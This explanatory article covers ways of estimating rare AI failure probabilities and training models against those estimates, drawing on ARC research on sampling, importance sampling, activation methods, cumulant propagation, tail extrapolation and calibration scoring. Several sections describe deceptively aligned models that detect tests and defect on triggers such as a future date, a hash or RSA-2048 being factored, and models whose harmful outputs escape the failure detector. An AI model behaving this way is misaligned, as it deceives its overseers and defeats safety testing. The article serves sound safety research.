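# Best-guess estimates of AI failure risk: how to tell whether they are calibrated, and what happens when models are trained against them

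## What a best-guess estimate of failure risk is, and why one would train against it

A best-guess estimate of failure risk is an approximate figure for how often an AI model will do something it must never do. Researchers usually compute it from the model's internal workings, without a proof that it is right and often without having seen the model fail. They want such estimates because the failures that worry them most may be far too rare to turn up in testing. They can also try to train the model to lower the estimate, but it is an open question whether the estimate would then still reflect the real risk.

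Much of the vocabulary comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post that Mark Xu published in September 2024 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe.

### The failure probability

ARC's running example is an AI assistant, a model M that reads a description x of an engineering project and outputs a suggestion M(x) for what to do. M is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They score how badly the model does on some examples, work out which way to move each weight to lower the score, take a small step that way, and repeat. The score is normally an average over examples, so this procedure gives developers little control over what M does on very unusual inputs.

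Two more ingredients pin down the risk. One is a distribution D, a rule that fixes how likely each possible input is. The other is a failure detector C, a rule or a second model that examines an output and returns 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is then

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

and p̂ is somebody's estimate of p. (If M picks its outputs partly at random, as chatbots do, one can count the random draws as part of x.) Given M, D and C, p is a definite number, even if nobody can work it out. That is a good part of the problem's attraction for theorists, who elsewhere in AI safety often have to argue about what they are trying to measure.

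The probability p depends on the model M, the inputs it receives, and the detector C. The same model has one failure probability on ordinary customer requests and another on requests that an attacker wrote. If C can't detect some kind of harm, p leaves that harm out. ARC assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and that some useful M almost never sets it off. In an appendix, ARC acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build such a detector. ARC also assumes that running C on every output after release would cost too much. Otherwise developers could block whatever C flags, although blocking an output might itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe fallback.

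### Where sampling runs out

The obvious way to measure p is naive sampling, which means running M on n random inputs from D and reporting the share that C flags. This works well for common failures. If p is one in a hundred, a million runs will contain about ten thousand failures, and the reported rate will typically be off by about one percent of p.

Now suppose the failure is rare, with a small probability p per run. The chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. With a billion runs, that chance is about 90% if p is one in ten billion, 100% to many decimal places if p is 10⁻²⁰, and exactly 100% if p is zero. A tester with a billion clean runs can reasonably rule out values of p above about three in a billion, since at that level a clean record would occur only one time in twenty. But the record can barely distinguish between values of p much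 smaller than 1/n, because a clean record is likely under all of them.

One reason a failure this rare can still matter is the number of queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. Suppose p is one in a hundred million. A test of a million runs will find no failures 99 times in 100, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will fail about ten times daily.

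The inputs a model meets in use may also differ from those in testing, which is called distribution shift. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) gives this as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities, because they can rise a lot when the inputs change. An input that D produces once in a trillion draws may be common next year. A small p on the test distribution is therefore more useful as a sign that M has some way of failing than as a forecast of how many failures there will be.

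The hardest case to catch is a model whose behaviour depends on whether it is in a test. Hilton's toy example is a model that uses whatever clues it can find in each input to work out what year it is. If the answer is earlier than 2032, it behaves just as its developers want; from 2032 on, it does something completely different. To catch this by trial, a tester has to produce an input that passes for one from 2032 or later. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model can notice that the rest of the text doesn't fit them. A harder version uses a cryptographic hash function, which is quick to compute but very hard to run backwards. If M misbehaves on exactly those inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, a tester may have no practical way to find one.

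Researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it has harmful aims and acts harmless during training so that it can pursue them later. Alignment Research Center staff argue that such a model, however good it is at recognising tests, will presumably make a mistake now and then, so its failure probability on test inputs is tiny but not zero. A benign model's should be far lower, because building a doomsday device takes a long series of correct steps that no system would complete by accident. If the gap is that wide, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still distinguish the two models. The argument has weaknesses, which they acknowledge in the post's appendices. The deceptive model might know of some harmful action that C has no chance of recognising, or be waiting for one particular input that the testers can't construct. In either case, its p on the testers' distribution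 may be no higher than a benign model's.

### Adversarial training and its limits

The standard remedy for rare failures is adversarial training. A red team, meaning people or programs whose job is to make the model fail, searches for inputs on which M misbehaves, and the developers train M until it stops misbehaving on them. This removes only the failures that the team finds. Ordinary users may give M inputs the team never considered, and attackers may search with more resources than the team had. People often get round a model's safeguards shortly after its release. A model that recognises a red team's inputs as a test can also behave well on those inputs and still misbehave on others.

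Xu suggests taking the red team's process for producing inputs, whatever it is, as D. Then p is the chance that a single attempt by the team succeeds. This probability is meaningful even if the team never succeeds, and it can differ greatly between two models on which the same team has failed a million times. One needs a way to estimate p without waiting for a success.

### A sampled rate, a certified bound and a best guess

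Here is ARC's illustration of how that might go. Suppose C converts each suggested action into a point in some abstract space, and flags the action if the point lies too far out in twenty particular directions at once. Suppose also that an analyst looks inside M and finds, for each direction, a feature (an internal signal) that pushes the output far out that way, and that each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the twenty features are independent, the chance that all of them are active together is

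(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

The analyst could not feasibly get this figure by sampling failures directly, because even at a billion runs a second, the expected wait for one failure is more than ten trillion times the age of the universe. Instead, the analyst measures only common events, each of which occurs about ten thousand times in a million runs, and multiplies their estimated probabilities.

Two other kinds of figure could be given for the same model. The sampled rate would be zero in any feasible number of runs. A certified bound is a number proved to be at least as large as p. If only the twenty individual rates are known for certain, the best such bound is 1/100, because all twenty features can't be active together more often than any one of them is. Those rates don't support a better bound, because the features might always switch on together, in which case p is exactly 1/100. The best guess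 of 10⁻⁴⁰ is far below the bound of 10⁻² because it assumes that the features are independent.

That assumption can be badly wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Suppose some condition inside M, true of one input in a million, switches on all twenty features together, and that they are otherwise independent. Each feature's rate then rises by about one part in ten thousand, which is too small to distinguish from noise in a test of a million runs. But the true p rises from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁶. A best guess is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of what the parts have in common, and estimation methods differ largely in how much of that they take into account.

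### Lowering the estimate by training

When developers calculate p̂ from M's weights, they can also calculate how it would change if they moved each weight a little, and use gradient descent to lower it. This doesn't work with a sampled failure rate when every run is clean, because the rate is zero and will nearly always stay zero after a small change to the weights. A calculated estimate of 10⁻¹² still varies with the weights, so developers can find which changes would lower it.

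Alignment Research Center's post describes a simple version of the procedure. The first step is to choose the input distribution, a bell curve with an adjustable centre and spread, that makes the estimated failure probability as high as possible. The second is to train M to make that estimate low. This is adversarial training in which the red team supplies a distribution of inputs instead of a single bad one, and the Center hopes it will cover a broader range of catastrophes.

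Hilton describes something similar for the 2032 model, except that he would use the estimate to select among models. The tester can't forge a convincing newspaper from 2032, partly because nobody knows who will be president. But the tester can fill in the president's name and other doubtful details at random, and if there is enough variety, the resulting distribution will include a newspaper that would pass, even if nobody knows which one. Suppose M has three neurons, each of which checks one such detail, and the bad behaviour follows when all three fire. An estimator that can detect this structure will return a p̂ above zero even though nobody has ever seen the three fire together, and selecting for a low p̂ gets rid of the structure. In principle, D doesn't even have to be something one can sample from. It could be "the inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", provided the estimator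 can work with that description.

Unlike adversarial training, which reduces failures that somebody has already found, training against a best-guess estimate might reduce failures that nobody has found. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents such estimates as a possible way to mitigate worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment. The method still requires imagination, though. When an audience member asked Hilton why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be informative about a more adversarial one, he answered that any adversarial training has the same difficulty, since somebody has to come up with plausible situations. He wasn't sure that this was a very good answer. The trigger must have some chance, however small, of appearing under D.

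### The difficulty, as readers raised it in 2024

A commenter on Xu's post asked why it didn't discuss certified robustness, the field that proves bounds on what a neural network can do when its input varies within a small region. The two approaches seemed nearly identical to the commenter, who had the impression that certified robustness methods gave very weak results. The commenter also asked why this project should do better than adversarial training.

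The author replied that the work is similar in kind but aims at a best guess, mostly because he didn't think formally verified estimates were tractable in general. A proof has to allow for everything that might happen at each layer of the network, and these allowances accumulate until, after a few layers, the bound is too wide to be useful. A best guess follows what will probably happen, so it needn't widen in that way. But he added that this brings the opposite problem of knowing whether the estimates are reasonable, especially when one trains against them.

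You can check a proof, but you can't check a guess of 10⁻⁴⁰ against what actually happens. The most we can ask is that the method behind the guess be calibrated, meaning that over many cases where it gives the same figure, the true probabilities average out to that figure.

The reader who raised certified robustness also asked why anyone should expect such an estimate to be feasible, since modelling the correlations between every pair of layers could take as much compute as training M, or more. The author answered that an estimator should track the correlations inside M that training selected, and may treat the rest as random.

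A later commenter in the thread had a broader worry, which was that an accurate estimate seems to require something like understanding of the input, while the standard of accuracy is very high and the method is meant to be purely algorithmic. The commenter's example was a model that will turn on its developers once somebody factors RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody knows, and that runs N separate checks to make sure the news is genuine. If the number has been factored, all N checks pass together. An estimator that misses this common cause multiplies N small probabilities, so its estimate is too low by a factor that grows exponentially with N. An estimator can also overestimate the risk. A model might be willing to invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never give real ones, and an estimator that can't tell fake from real will put the risk too high.

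The commenter granted that this doesn't prove the project impossible, since gradient descent is also purely algorithmic and produced the model's understanding. Still, they thought the chance of success was fairly low. The author agreed that it was "overall not that likely that everything pans out as hoped", but mentioned other routes, such as learning part of the estimate from experiments.

Another commenter pointed out that the failure detector, C, faces the same pressure. If M learns to produce harmful outputs that C doesn't flag, p falls while the harm remains, and even a perfect estimate of p wouldn't help. The reply accepted this, but added that a detector with even a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would probably be good enough.

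The problem with p̂ remains even with a perfect detector, because gradient descent minimizes p̂ rather than p. If training halves the rate of each of the twenty features, to one in two hundred, the estimate drops from 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 10⁻⁴⁶. The true probability drops with it if the features are still independent. But if the same training has also made them always fire together, the true probability is now one in two hundred, while the estimate is still about 10⁻⁴⁶.

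## How the estimates are computed and where each can go wrong

Whether p̂ stays close to p when developers train a model to lower p̂ depends on how they compute p̂. Researchers have four main methods: they can search for failing inputs and correct for having searched, recombine the internal values that a model produces on ordinary inputs, use formulas to calculate how the network transforms a description of the input distribution, or extrapolate from how close ordinary inputs come to failing. Each method relies on an assumption in place of data on failures that nobody observed.

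*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up a test problem for such methods. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. In the test problem, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, and it fails if that token is t, a particular token chosen in advance. Token t needn't be harmful itself; it stands in for a harmful output, so detecting a failure only requires checking whether the model output t. Because the model always picks the token with the highest logit, all the randomness is in the input. Angell and colleagues study the tail risk that remains when the model picks its outputs at random.

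### Importance sampling and splitting

Suppose a tester draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which failures are common. The raw failure rate will be far too high, but the tester can correct it. Write F(x) = 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't, and write D(x) and Q(x) for the chance of drawing x under each distribution. Then

p = Σ D(x) · F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · F(x).

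The right-hand side is an average over inputs from Q, so the tester samples inputs from Q, weights each failure by D(x)/Q(x), counts every other run as zero, and takes the mean. The identity is exact as long as Q can produce every failing input that D can.

Suppose a model fails when five particular positions in the text hold five particular words. D puts each word in its place independently one time in a hundred, so p is 10⁻¹⁰. If Q instead puts each word in its place independently half the time, one run in 32 fails. Each failure has a weight of (1/50)⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the mean over all runs is again 10⁻¹⁰. A few thousand runs from Q are enough to estimate p.

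Wu and Hilton give two ways to choose Q, which is the difficult step. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, builds Q separately for each position. The gradient of t's logit with respect to the input gives a rough, linear estimate s of how much each possible token at each position would raise that logit. The method then multiplies the token's original probability by e^(s/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly Q favors tokens that raise the logit. Because this Q treats positions as independent and their effects as additive, it can miss a failure that requires two tokens together when neither raises the logit much alone.

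Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling drops both restrictions. Its Q gives a whole text x a probability proportional to D(x) · e^(ℓ(x)/T), where ℓ(x) is t's logit on x. The tester can't sample from Q directly, so they take a random walk through texts. At each step they propose changing a token, using the gradient to pick promising replacements, then accept or reject the change by a rule that makes the walk visit texts in proportion to Q in the long run. The constant of proportionality is also unknown, but the weights D(x)/Q(x) must average one over Q, so the tester can estimate it from the same samples.

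Both versions return zero if no sampled input fails, because every term in the mean has F(x) as a factor. A zero may mean that p is zero, or that the sampling missed the inputs that fail. A partial miss is harder to notice. Suppose the five-word model also fails on an unrelated pattern that D produces once in a hundred million inputs and that Q makes no more likely. The true p is now about 10⁻⁸, but a few thousand runs from Q will almost never include the new pattern, so the tester will typically report 10⁻¹⁰ as before, which is a hundred times too low. The estimate is still right when averaged over endless repetitions, because the pattern gets a vastly larger weight when it does appear.

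Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that Q has to cover every region where failures occur, and that building such a Q generally requires already knowing what the tester is trying to find out. The tester also has to know D(x) for each sampled text, which is possible when D is defined by a formula but not when D is whatever customers send.

Gradient descent can't use the estimate directly, because F(x) is either 0 or 1 and a small change to the model's parameters usually leaves every F(x) unchanged. Developers can instead train the model to lower t's logit on the failing inputs that the search found. This is a weighted form of adversarial training, and Wu and Hilton describe minimizing a probability estimate as a generalization of adversarial training.

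Adaptive multilevel splitting doesn't need a good Q from the start. The tester chooses a score s(x) that measures how near an input is to failing, such as t's logit minus its best rival's, and picks levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K means failure. Then

p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)].

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the steps. The tester draws samples from the original distribution and sets the first level from their scores, for instance at the cutoff for the top tenth. The tester then replaces every sample below the level with a copy of one that survived. Next, the tester moves the copies in random steps, rejecting any step that would take a copy below the level, so that they spread out over the region above it. Then the next round begins. The estimate p̂ is the product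 of the fractions that survive each round, so eight rounds in which one sample in ten survives give p̂ = 10⁻⁸.

In its ideal form this estimate is unbiased. It works well only if a higher score leads towards failure and the random steps can reach every part of the region above each level. It would not work for a model that misbehaves on inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros, because inputs with nearly the right hash are no closer to inputs with the right one. The estimate is also a product of counts, so it has the same gradient problem as importance sampling.

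### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation doesn't require a failing input. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The last layer's list determines the logits almost directly, so a tester can quickly check whether any such list, real or invented, would make the model output t.

Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind is Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The tester runs n ordinary inputs, records the final activations u₁ to uₙ, and "whitens" them. Whitening is a shift and a linear transformation after which the activations average zero, vary equally in all directions, and have no correlation between any two perpendicular directions. Next the tester picks one direction, the one that leads from the average to the nearest activations that would produce t. Every recorded activation then splits into two parts,

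uᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ,

where aᵢ lies along the chosen direction and bᵢ is everything else. Finally the tester pairs each a with each b, including those from different inputs. This gives n² synthetic activations aᵢ + bⱼ, and p̂ is the share of them that would make the model output t. With ten thousand runs, the smallest estimate above zero is one in a hundred million instead of one in ten thousand. (A program needn't try all the pairs. For each b it can work out which values of a would produce t, and count those.)

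The pairing is valid if a and b are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other. Whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, meaning that they have no straight-line relationship. If the activations are Gaussian, being uncorrelated also makes them independent, but other activations can be uncorrelated and still strongly dependent.

As a simplified example, suppose b is a single number, and one input in a hundred sends both a and b to either +5 or −5, with independent signs, while on all other inputs both stay close to zero. The correlation between a and b is zero. If failure requires both to be at +5, its true probability is 1/400. But a and b are each at +5 on one input in 200, so the recombined estimate is 1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000, a hundred times too low. If failure instead requires a to be at +5 while b is near zero, it never happens, but the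 recombined estimate is about 1/200. Parulekar and Liu observe that language-model activations do have heavy tails and outliers that can survive whitening, and that on rare events the distortion mainly causes overestimation.

Wu and Hilton also describe a cruder method, Gaussian Logit Difference. The tester records how far t's logit falls short of the highest logit on each ordinary input, fits a bell curve to these shortfalls, and takes the fraction of the curve below zero as p̂. If the average shortfall is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, zero is five standard deviations below the average, and p̂ is about three in ten million. The estimate can be wrong because it depends on the tail of the curve, where there is no data, while the curve is determined almost entirely by ordinary inputs.

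Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, runs the splitting procedure on activations instead of texts. They fit a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian to the recorded activations, then move samples through it, using its gradient to keep them near activations the model could plausibly produce. The fitted distribution replaces the independence assumption of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and working with activations avoids a search through discrete texts. But the product of the factors is now the probability of failure under the fitted distribution, so any mismatch between that distribution and the real activations introduces error into p̂.

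Developers can train a model directly on only some of these estimates. The bell-curve formula is suitable because its result changes smoothly with the model's weights. Quadratic Logit Decomposition and splitting both end in a count, so their exact values have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and developers would have to smooth them first.

### Gaussian and cumulant propagation

The methods so far all start by running the model. Another approach starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates what each layer does to it. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes the general method, which alternates between two kinds of step. A deduction step computes exactly what the next operation does to the current description of the activations. The result is usually too complicated to carry further, so a projection step replaces it with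 the closest member of some simpler family. All the error comes from the projections, because the final answer would be exact without them.

Covariance propagation uses Gaussians as the simpler family. The analyst carries forward only the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair, and can calculate exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix changes them. The difficulty arises at the nonlinear units. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

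Take a single ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean μ = −1 and standard deviation σ = 1. Write φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and α for μ/σ, here −1. The output then has

mean = μΦ(α) + σφ(α) = −0.159 + 0.242 = 0.083,

mean square = (σ² + μ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α) = 0.317 − 0.242 = 0.075.

The variance is 0.075 − 0.083² = 0.068, so the standard deviation is 0.26. Everything up to this point is exact. The analyst then does the projection by treating the output as Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation.

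For this one unit, the Gaussian that replaced the real output is a very poor approximation in the tail. The real output is exactly zero 84% of the time. It exceeds 2 whenever the input does, which happens about once in 740 runs because 2 is three standard deviations above the input's mean. Under the Gaussian, 2 is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, and the output exceeds it with probability about 10⁻¹³.

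The method is workable because each unit in the next layer adds up hundreds of outputs, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian even if none of them is. One measure of the remaining error is skewness, or lopsidedness, which is zero for a Gaussian. It is about 4.1 for our ReLU's output and about 0.26 for the average of 256 independent copies.

Even a skewness of 0.26 is too large to ignore far from the mean. A Gaussian quantity has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of exceeding its mean by more than four standard deviations. The leading correction for this skewness raises that to about 12 in 100,000. For a skewness of −0.26, the same correction gives about −5 in 100,000, which can't be a probability, so the estimate would need further corrections.

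Cumulant propagation supplies such corrections systematically. The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order ones are its covariances. Those of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution differs from a Gaussian. The analyst picks a maximum order K and propagates all the cumulants up to that order through each layer. A higher K keeps more of the distribution's shape but takes more compute.

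At the nonlinear units, the analyst has to cut off an infinite series. For two Gaussian inputs, the series for the covariance of the outputs contains successive powers of the inputs' covariance. If two ReLUs like ours have inputs with a covariance of 0.1, the leading term is 0.159² × 0.1 = 0.0025 and the next adds only 0.0003, so dropping the later terms loses little. But an input's covariance with itself is its variance, here 1, and powers of 1 don't shrink. The analyst therefore has to calculate the variances separately, as we did above.

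Another simple family, described in the Alignment Research Center's 2024 post, treats activations as sums of independent features, each of which is usually switched off. The analyst chooses each layer's features to fit the activations as closely as possible. But the closest overall fit may not give the best estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A feature for lethality might matter a lot to that estimate yet barely improve the fit on typical inputs, so the fitting procedure could leave it out.

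All the formulas here vary smoothly with the weights, so developers can use gradient descent to lower the estimate.

### A theorem about random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that cumulant propagation works for one class of networks, wide random MLPs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. (The first author is Wilson Wu, also of the Alignment Research Center, not Gabriel Wu, who wrote the thesis and co-wrote the paper with Hilton.)

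Fix the number of layers, make each layer w units wide, and use polynomials as the nonlinear functions. Draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/w, and call the resulting set of weights W. Now feed the network standard Gaussian inputs, and let m(W) be the true average of one of its outputs. The theorem says that there is a procedure which takes W and a tolerance ε and returns an estimate m̂(W) such that, as w grows,

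E_W[(m̂(W) − m(W))²] = O(ε²).

The mean squared error is at most a constant times ε². The tolerance ε may shrink as the network's width w grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/w. The procedure takes O(w²/ε²) time, the same as naive sampling, which needs about 1/ε² runs of w² steps each. If ε² is at most of order 1/w², a faster version takes O(w/ε²) time, a factor of w less than sampling.

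The procedure estimates the output of one particular network from its weights, but the subscript in E_W means that the guarantee covers only the error averaged over all the networks one might have drawn. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁶ would still allow one network in ten thousand to be off by 0.1. That may be tolerable for networks drawn at random, but a trained network is selected by gradient descent and may well be one of the exceptions. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for networks before training. To extend it, they suggest treating trained weights as a structured part that training selected plus a random remainder. They think identifying the structure will probably require access to the training history.

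The theorem also guarantees little about very small probabilities. If the last operation in the network is a threshold, the average output is the probability of crossing it. Thresholds and ReLUs aren't polynomials, but the team expects the proof to extend to such functions with more work. However, the theorem limits only the absolute error, and answering zero every time gives a mean squared error below 10⁻⁶ on any collection of networks whose true probabilities are all under one in a thousand. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ therefore has to be tested to find out whether it is accurate.

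The estimates become less accurate with depth because each layer adds its own approximation error. For a network with L layers between input and output, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/w)^K. The error of naive sampling doesn't grow with depth. Their method also needs an input distribution with a closed form, and they list inputs known only through examples as an open problem.

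### A network that compares h(x) with itself

The Alignment Research Center's post contains a small example, by Thomas Read, showing how a layer-by-layer calculation can fail completely. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no visible pattern. The network's first layer takes x and outputs the pair (x, h(x)). The second layer takes a pair (x, y), recomputes h(x), and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

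The network always outputs 1, since it compares h(x) with itself. But an analyst who describes the network one layer at a time can't keep the relationship between x and h(x), because h is too complicated for any simple family of distributions to capture. After the first layer, the analyst's description contains x and, in place of h(x), an unrelated coin flip y. When the second layer computes h(x) again, the result looks like another coin flip, independent of y. Two independent coin flips agree half the time, so the analyst estimates 0.5 instead of 1.

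The estimate can be too low or too high. If a failure needed forty such comparisons to succeed, using forty unrelated functions, the estimate would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, but the model would fail every time. If a failure needed one comparison to come out unequal, the estimate would be 0.5, but the model would never fail. Fixing this case requires recognizing that both layers compute the same thing and treating h(x) as one coin flip instead of two, which means describing all the layers together.

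A joint description has its own difficulty, which the post illustrates with an argument by Eric Neyman. A model might check its internal values for consistency. These checks always pass, because all the values come from the same input. If the analyst's description gives some probability to inconsistent values, the estimate will include failed checks that can't happen. Allowing only consistent values would avoid this, but the description would then amount to a distribution over real inputs, and p̂ could be above zero only if some real input fails.

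Suppose there are N possible inputs, and that in a large collection of functions, half fail on no input and half fail on exactly one. Suppose also that nobody can tell the two kinds apart in a feasible time. The sensible estimate of the failure probability for any function in the collection is 1/(2N), but no distribution over inputs can reliably produce that estimate without locating the failing input, which is infeasible. The Center concludes that estimates should probably come from high-level properties such as means and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution has those properties. Cumulant propagation works this way. However, the resulting numbers can be inconsistent with one another, as with the negative probability above.

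### Extending the tail of observed risk scores

The only thing tail extrapolation needs from inside the model is a risk score for each input, which is higher the closer the model comes to failing. Jones and colleagues introduced the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Schwarzer and Niekum describe the score for a language model as −log(−log q(x)), where q(x) is the probability that the model shows some unwanted behaviour on input x.

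The tester scores n inputs and keeps the k highest scores, usually ten. The i-th highest gets an estimated survival probability of about i/n, the share of all inputs that score at least that high. (Schwarzer and Niekum use i/(n + 1).) The tester then plots the logarithm of the survival probability S against the score τ, fits a straight line

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

by least squares, and extends it to scores that nobody has observed. For a deployment of N inputs, the forecast is the score at which the line reaches 1/N, which is −(log N + b)/a. This isn't a ceiling. The worst of N inputs will exceed the true one-in-N score about 63% of the time.

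Suppose a tester scores about a thousand prompts, and q is the probability that the model shows the behaviour on a given prompt. On the worst prompt q is one in ten thousand, and on the tenth worst it is one in a million. If the points between them lie on a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log q for the worst prompt by 1.5. Extending the line three more steps, to a million prompts, gives a q of about 6.5% on the worst one. The same line can be used to estimate how many prompts would fail, where a failure is a prompt that produces the behaviour at least half the time. That share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, though none of the prompts the tester scored produced the behaviour more than one time in ten thousand.

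The forecast assumes that the log survival probability is close to a straight line in the far tail. This is true of exponential distributions and approximately true of some others. A Gaussian's log survival curve bends downwards, so a straight line overestimates the tail probability and the forecast is too pessimistic. Distributions with heavier tails than the exponential tend to make the forecast too optimistic. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores on a collection of real chatbot conversations and found that the tails differed greatly between scores and between sample sizes.

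The method is also provably biased. With ten scores and a deployment from a few times to ten thousand times the size of the sample, it tends to predict too high a worst score, even if the tail is exactly exponential. For a safety test, overestimating the worst score is better than underestimating it.

The method also requires a sample that represents the deep tail. Without one, it can underestimate the risk. Suppose one prompt in 30,000 belongs to a special class on which the model does very badly. A sample of a thousand prompts has a 97% chance of missing the class, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will encounter it about three times. If the sample misses the class, the ten highest scores and the line fitted to them are the same as if the class didn't exist, so a good fit doesn't rule it out.

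The forecast is differentiable if the risk score varies smoothly with the model's weights and none of the scores that determine the line are tied. Developers could then train the model to lower the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum train on a related quantity, the gap between the forecast and the worst scores in a larger sample.

| Method | What has to be true | Typical direction of error | Can gradient descent lower it? |
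|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The search covers every important way of failing | Too low, often exactly zero | Not directly; developers can train on the failing inputs it finds |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | Higher scores lead to failure, and random steps can reach the whole region above each level | Too low if the samples get stuck; either way if the analyst uses a fitted distribution of activations | Not directly, because it multiplies counts |
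| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | The two uncorrelated parts of each activation are also independent | Either way; mostly too high on rare events | Only after smoothing |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | The shortfall of the target's logit follows a bell curve far into the tail | Too low for heavy tails, too high for thin ones | Yes |
| Gaussian and cumulant propagation | The correlations and higher cumulants that the analyst drops don't matter | Either way; too low when parts of a failure share a cause that the analyst has dropped | Yes |
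| Tail extrapolation | Log survival is a straight line in the tail, and the sample includes every kind of bad input | Usually too high; too low when the sample misses a rare kind of failure | Yes, if the risk score is differentiable and there are no ties |

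## Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

A model has one failure probability for a given input distribution and failure detector. If that probability is 10⁻⁹ and a method returns 10⁻⁸, the estimate is ten times too high. A single estimate can be accurate, but it can't be calibrated, because calibration is a property of a set of estimates.

### Calibration over a population

The standard example comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, takes all the days on which a forecaster gave about the same chance of rain, say 30%, and works out how often it rained on them. A well-calibrated forecaster is one for whom, in the long run, it rains on 30% of those days, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster quotes. Dawid doubts that there is a useful notion of the "true" chance of rain on a given day, so his definition uses only what happened. A model's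 failure probability is a definite number, so the definition given earlier compares estimates with p itself. In symbols, for a stated population of cases, it requires that

E[p | p̂] = p̂.

The cases can be different models or different target outputs of the same model. Wu and Hilton's test problem gives many cases for each model, because any token in the vocabulary can be the target t.

An estimator can be calibrated over one population and not over another. Suppose it returns 10⁻⁶ for two hundred targets. For the hundred whose inputs are English text, p is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, and for the hundred whose inputs are Python code, p is 10⁻⁷. The average is 10⁻⁶, so the estimator is calibrated over all two hundred, but it is ten times too high on code. A stricter test also checks subsets. Dawid proves that a weather forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be calibrated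 on any long series of days, provided that each day is chosen without regard to that day's weather. Without this condition, anyone could make a good forecaster look bad by picking only the days when it rained.

Calibration is also very easy to achieve. An estimator that always returns the population's average failure probability is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) recommend making forecasts as sharp (concentrated on few possibilities) as possible while keeping them calibrated. For estimates of p, this means separating the cases as far as the evidence allows. A good score has to get worse both when the estimates are off on average and when they fail to separate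 cases that differ.

### Proper scores, and the trouble with squared error

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952, and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

Some natural scores aren't proper. Let Y be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let the penalty be the absolute error |Y − p̂|. An estimator who believes that the chance of failure is 1% has an expected penalty of

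0.01 × (1 − p̂) + 0.99 × p̂ = 0.01 + 0.98p̂,

which is lowest at p̂ = 0. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses this penalty as an example of an improper rule. For rare failures it would be disastrous, since the best report is zero for every failure less likely than not.

Squared error, (p − p̂)², is proper, but it barely penalizes errors in tiny probabilities. Suppose one target has p = 10⁻⁵ and the estimator returns twice that. The penalty is 10⁻¹⁰. If another target has p = 10⁻⁹ and the estimator returns 10⁻⁶, the estimate is a thousand times too high, yet the penalty is only about 10⁻¹². Averaged over many targets, squared error mostly measures how well a method does on the few with the highest probabilities.

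### The Itakura–Saito loss

One can fix this by changing how much an error costs at different points on the scale. Imagine sliding the estimate from the true value p to the reported value p̂. At each point t on the way, charge the distance from the truth multiplied by a price w(t), which must be positive. The total is

loss = ∫ (t − p) · w(t) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

If w is constant, this is squared error up to a constant factor. The total is zero when p̂ = p and positive otherwise.

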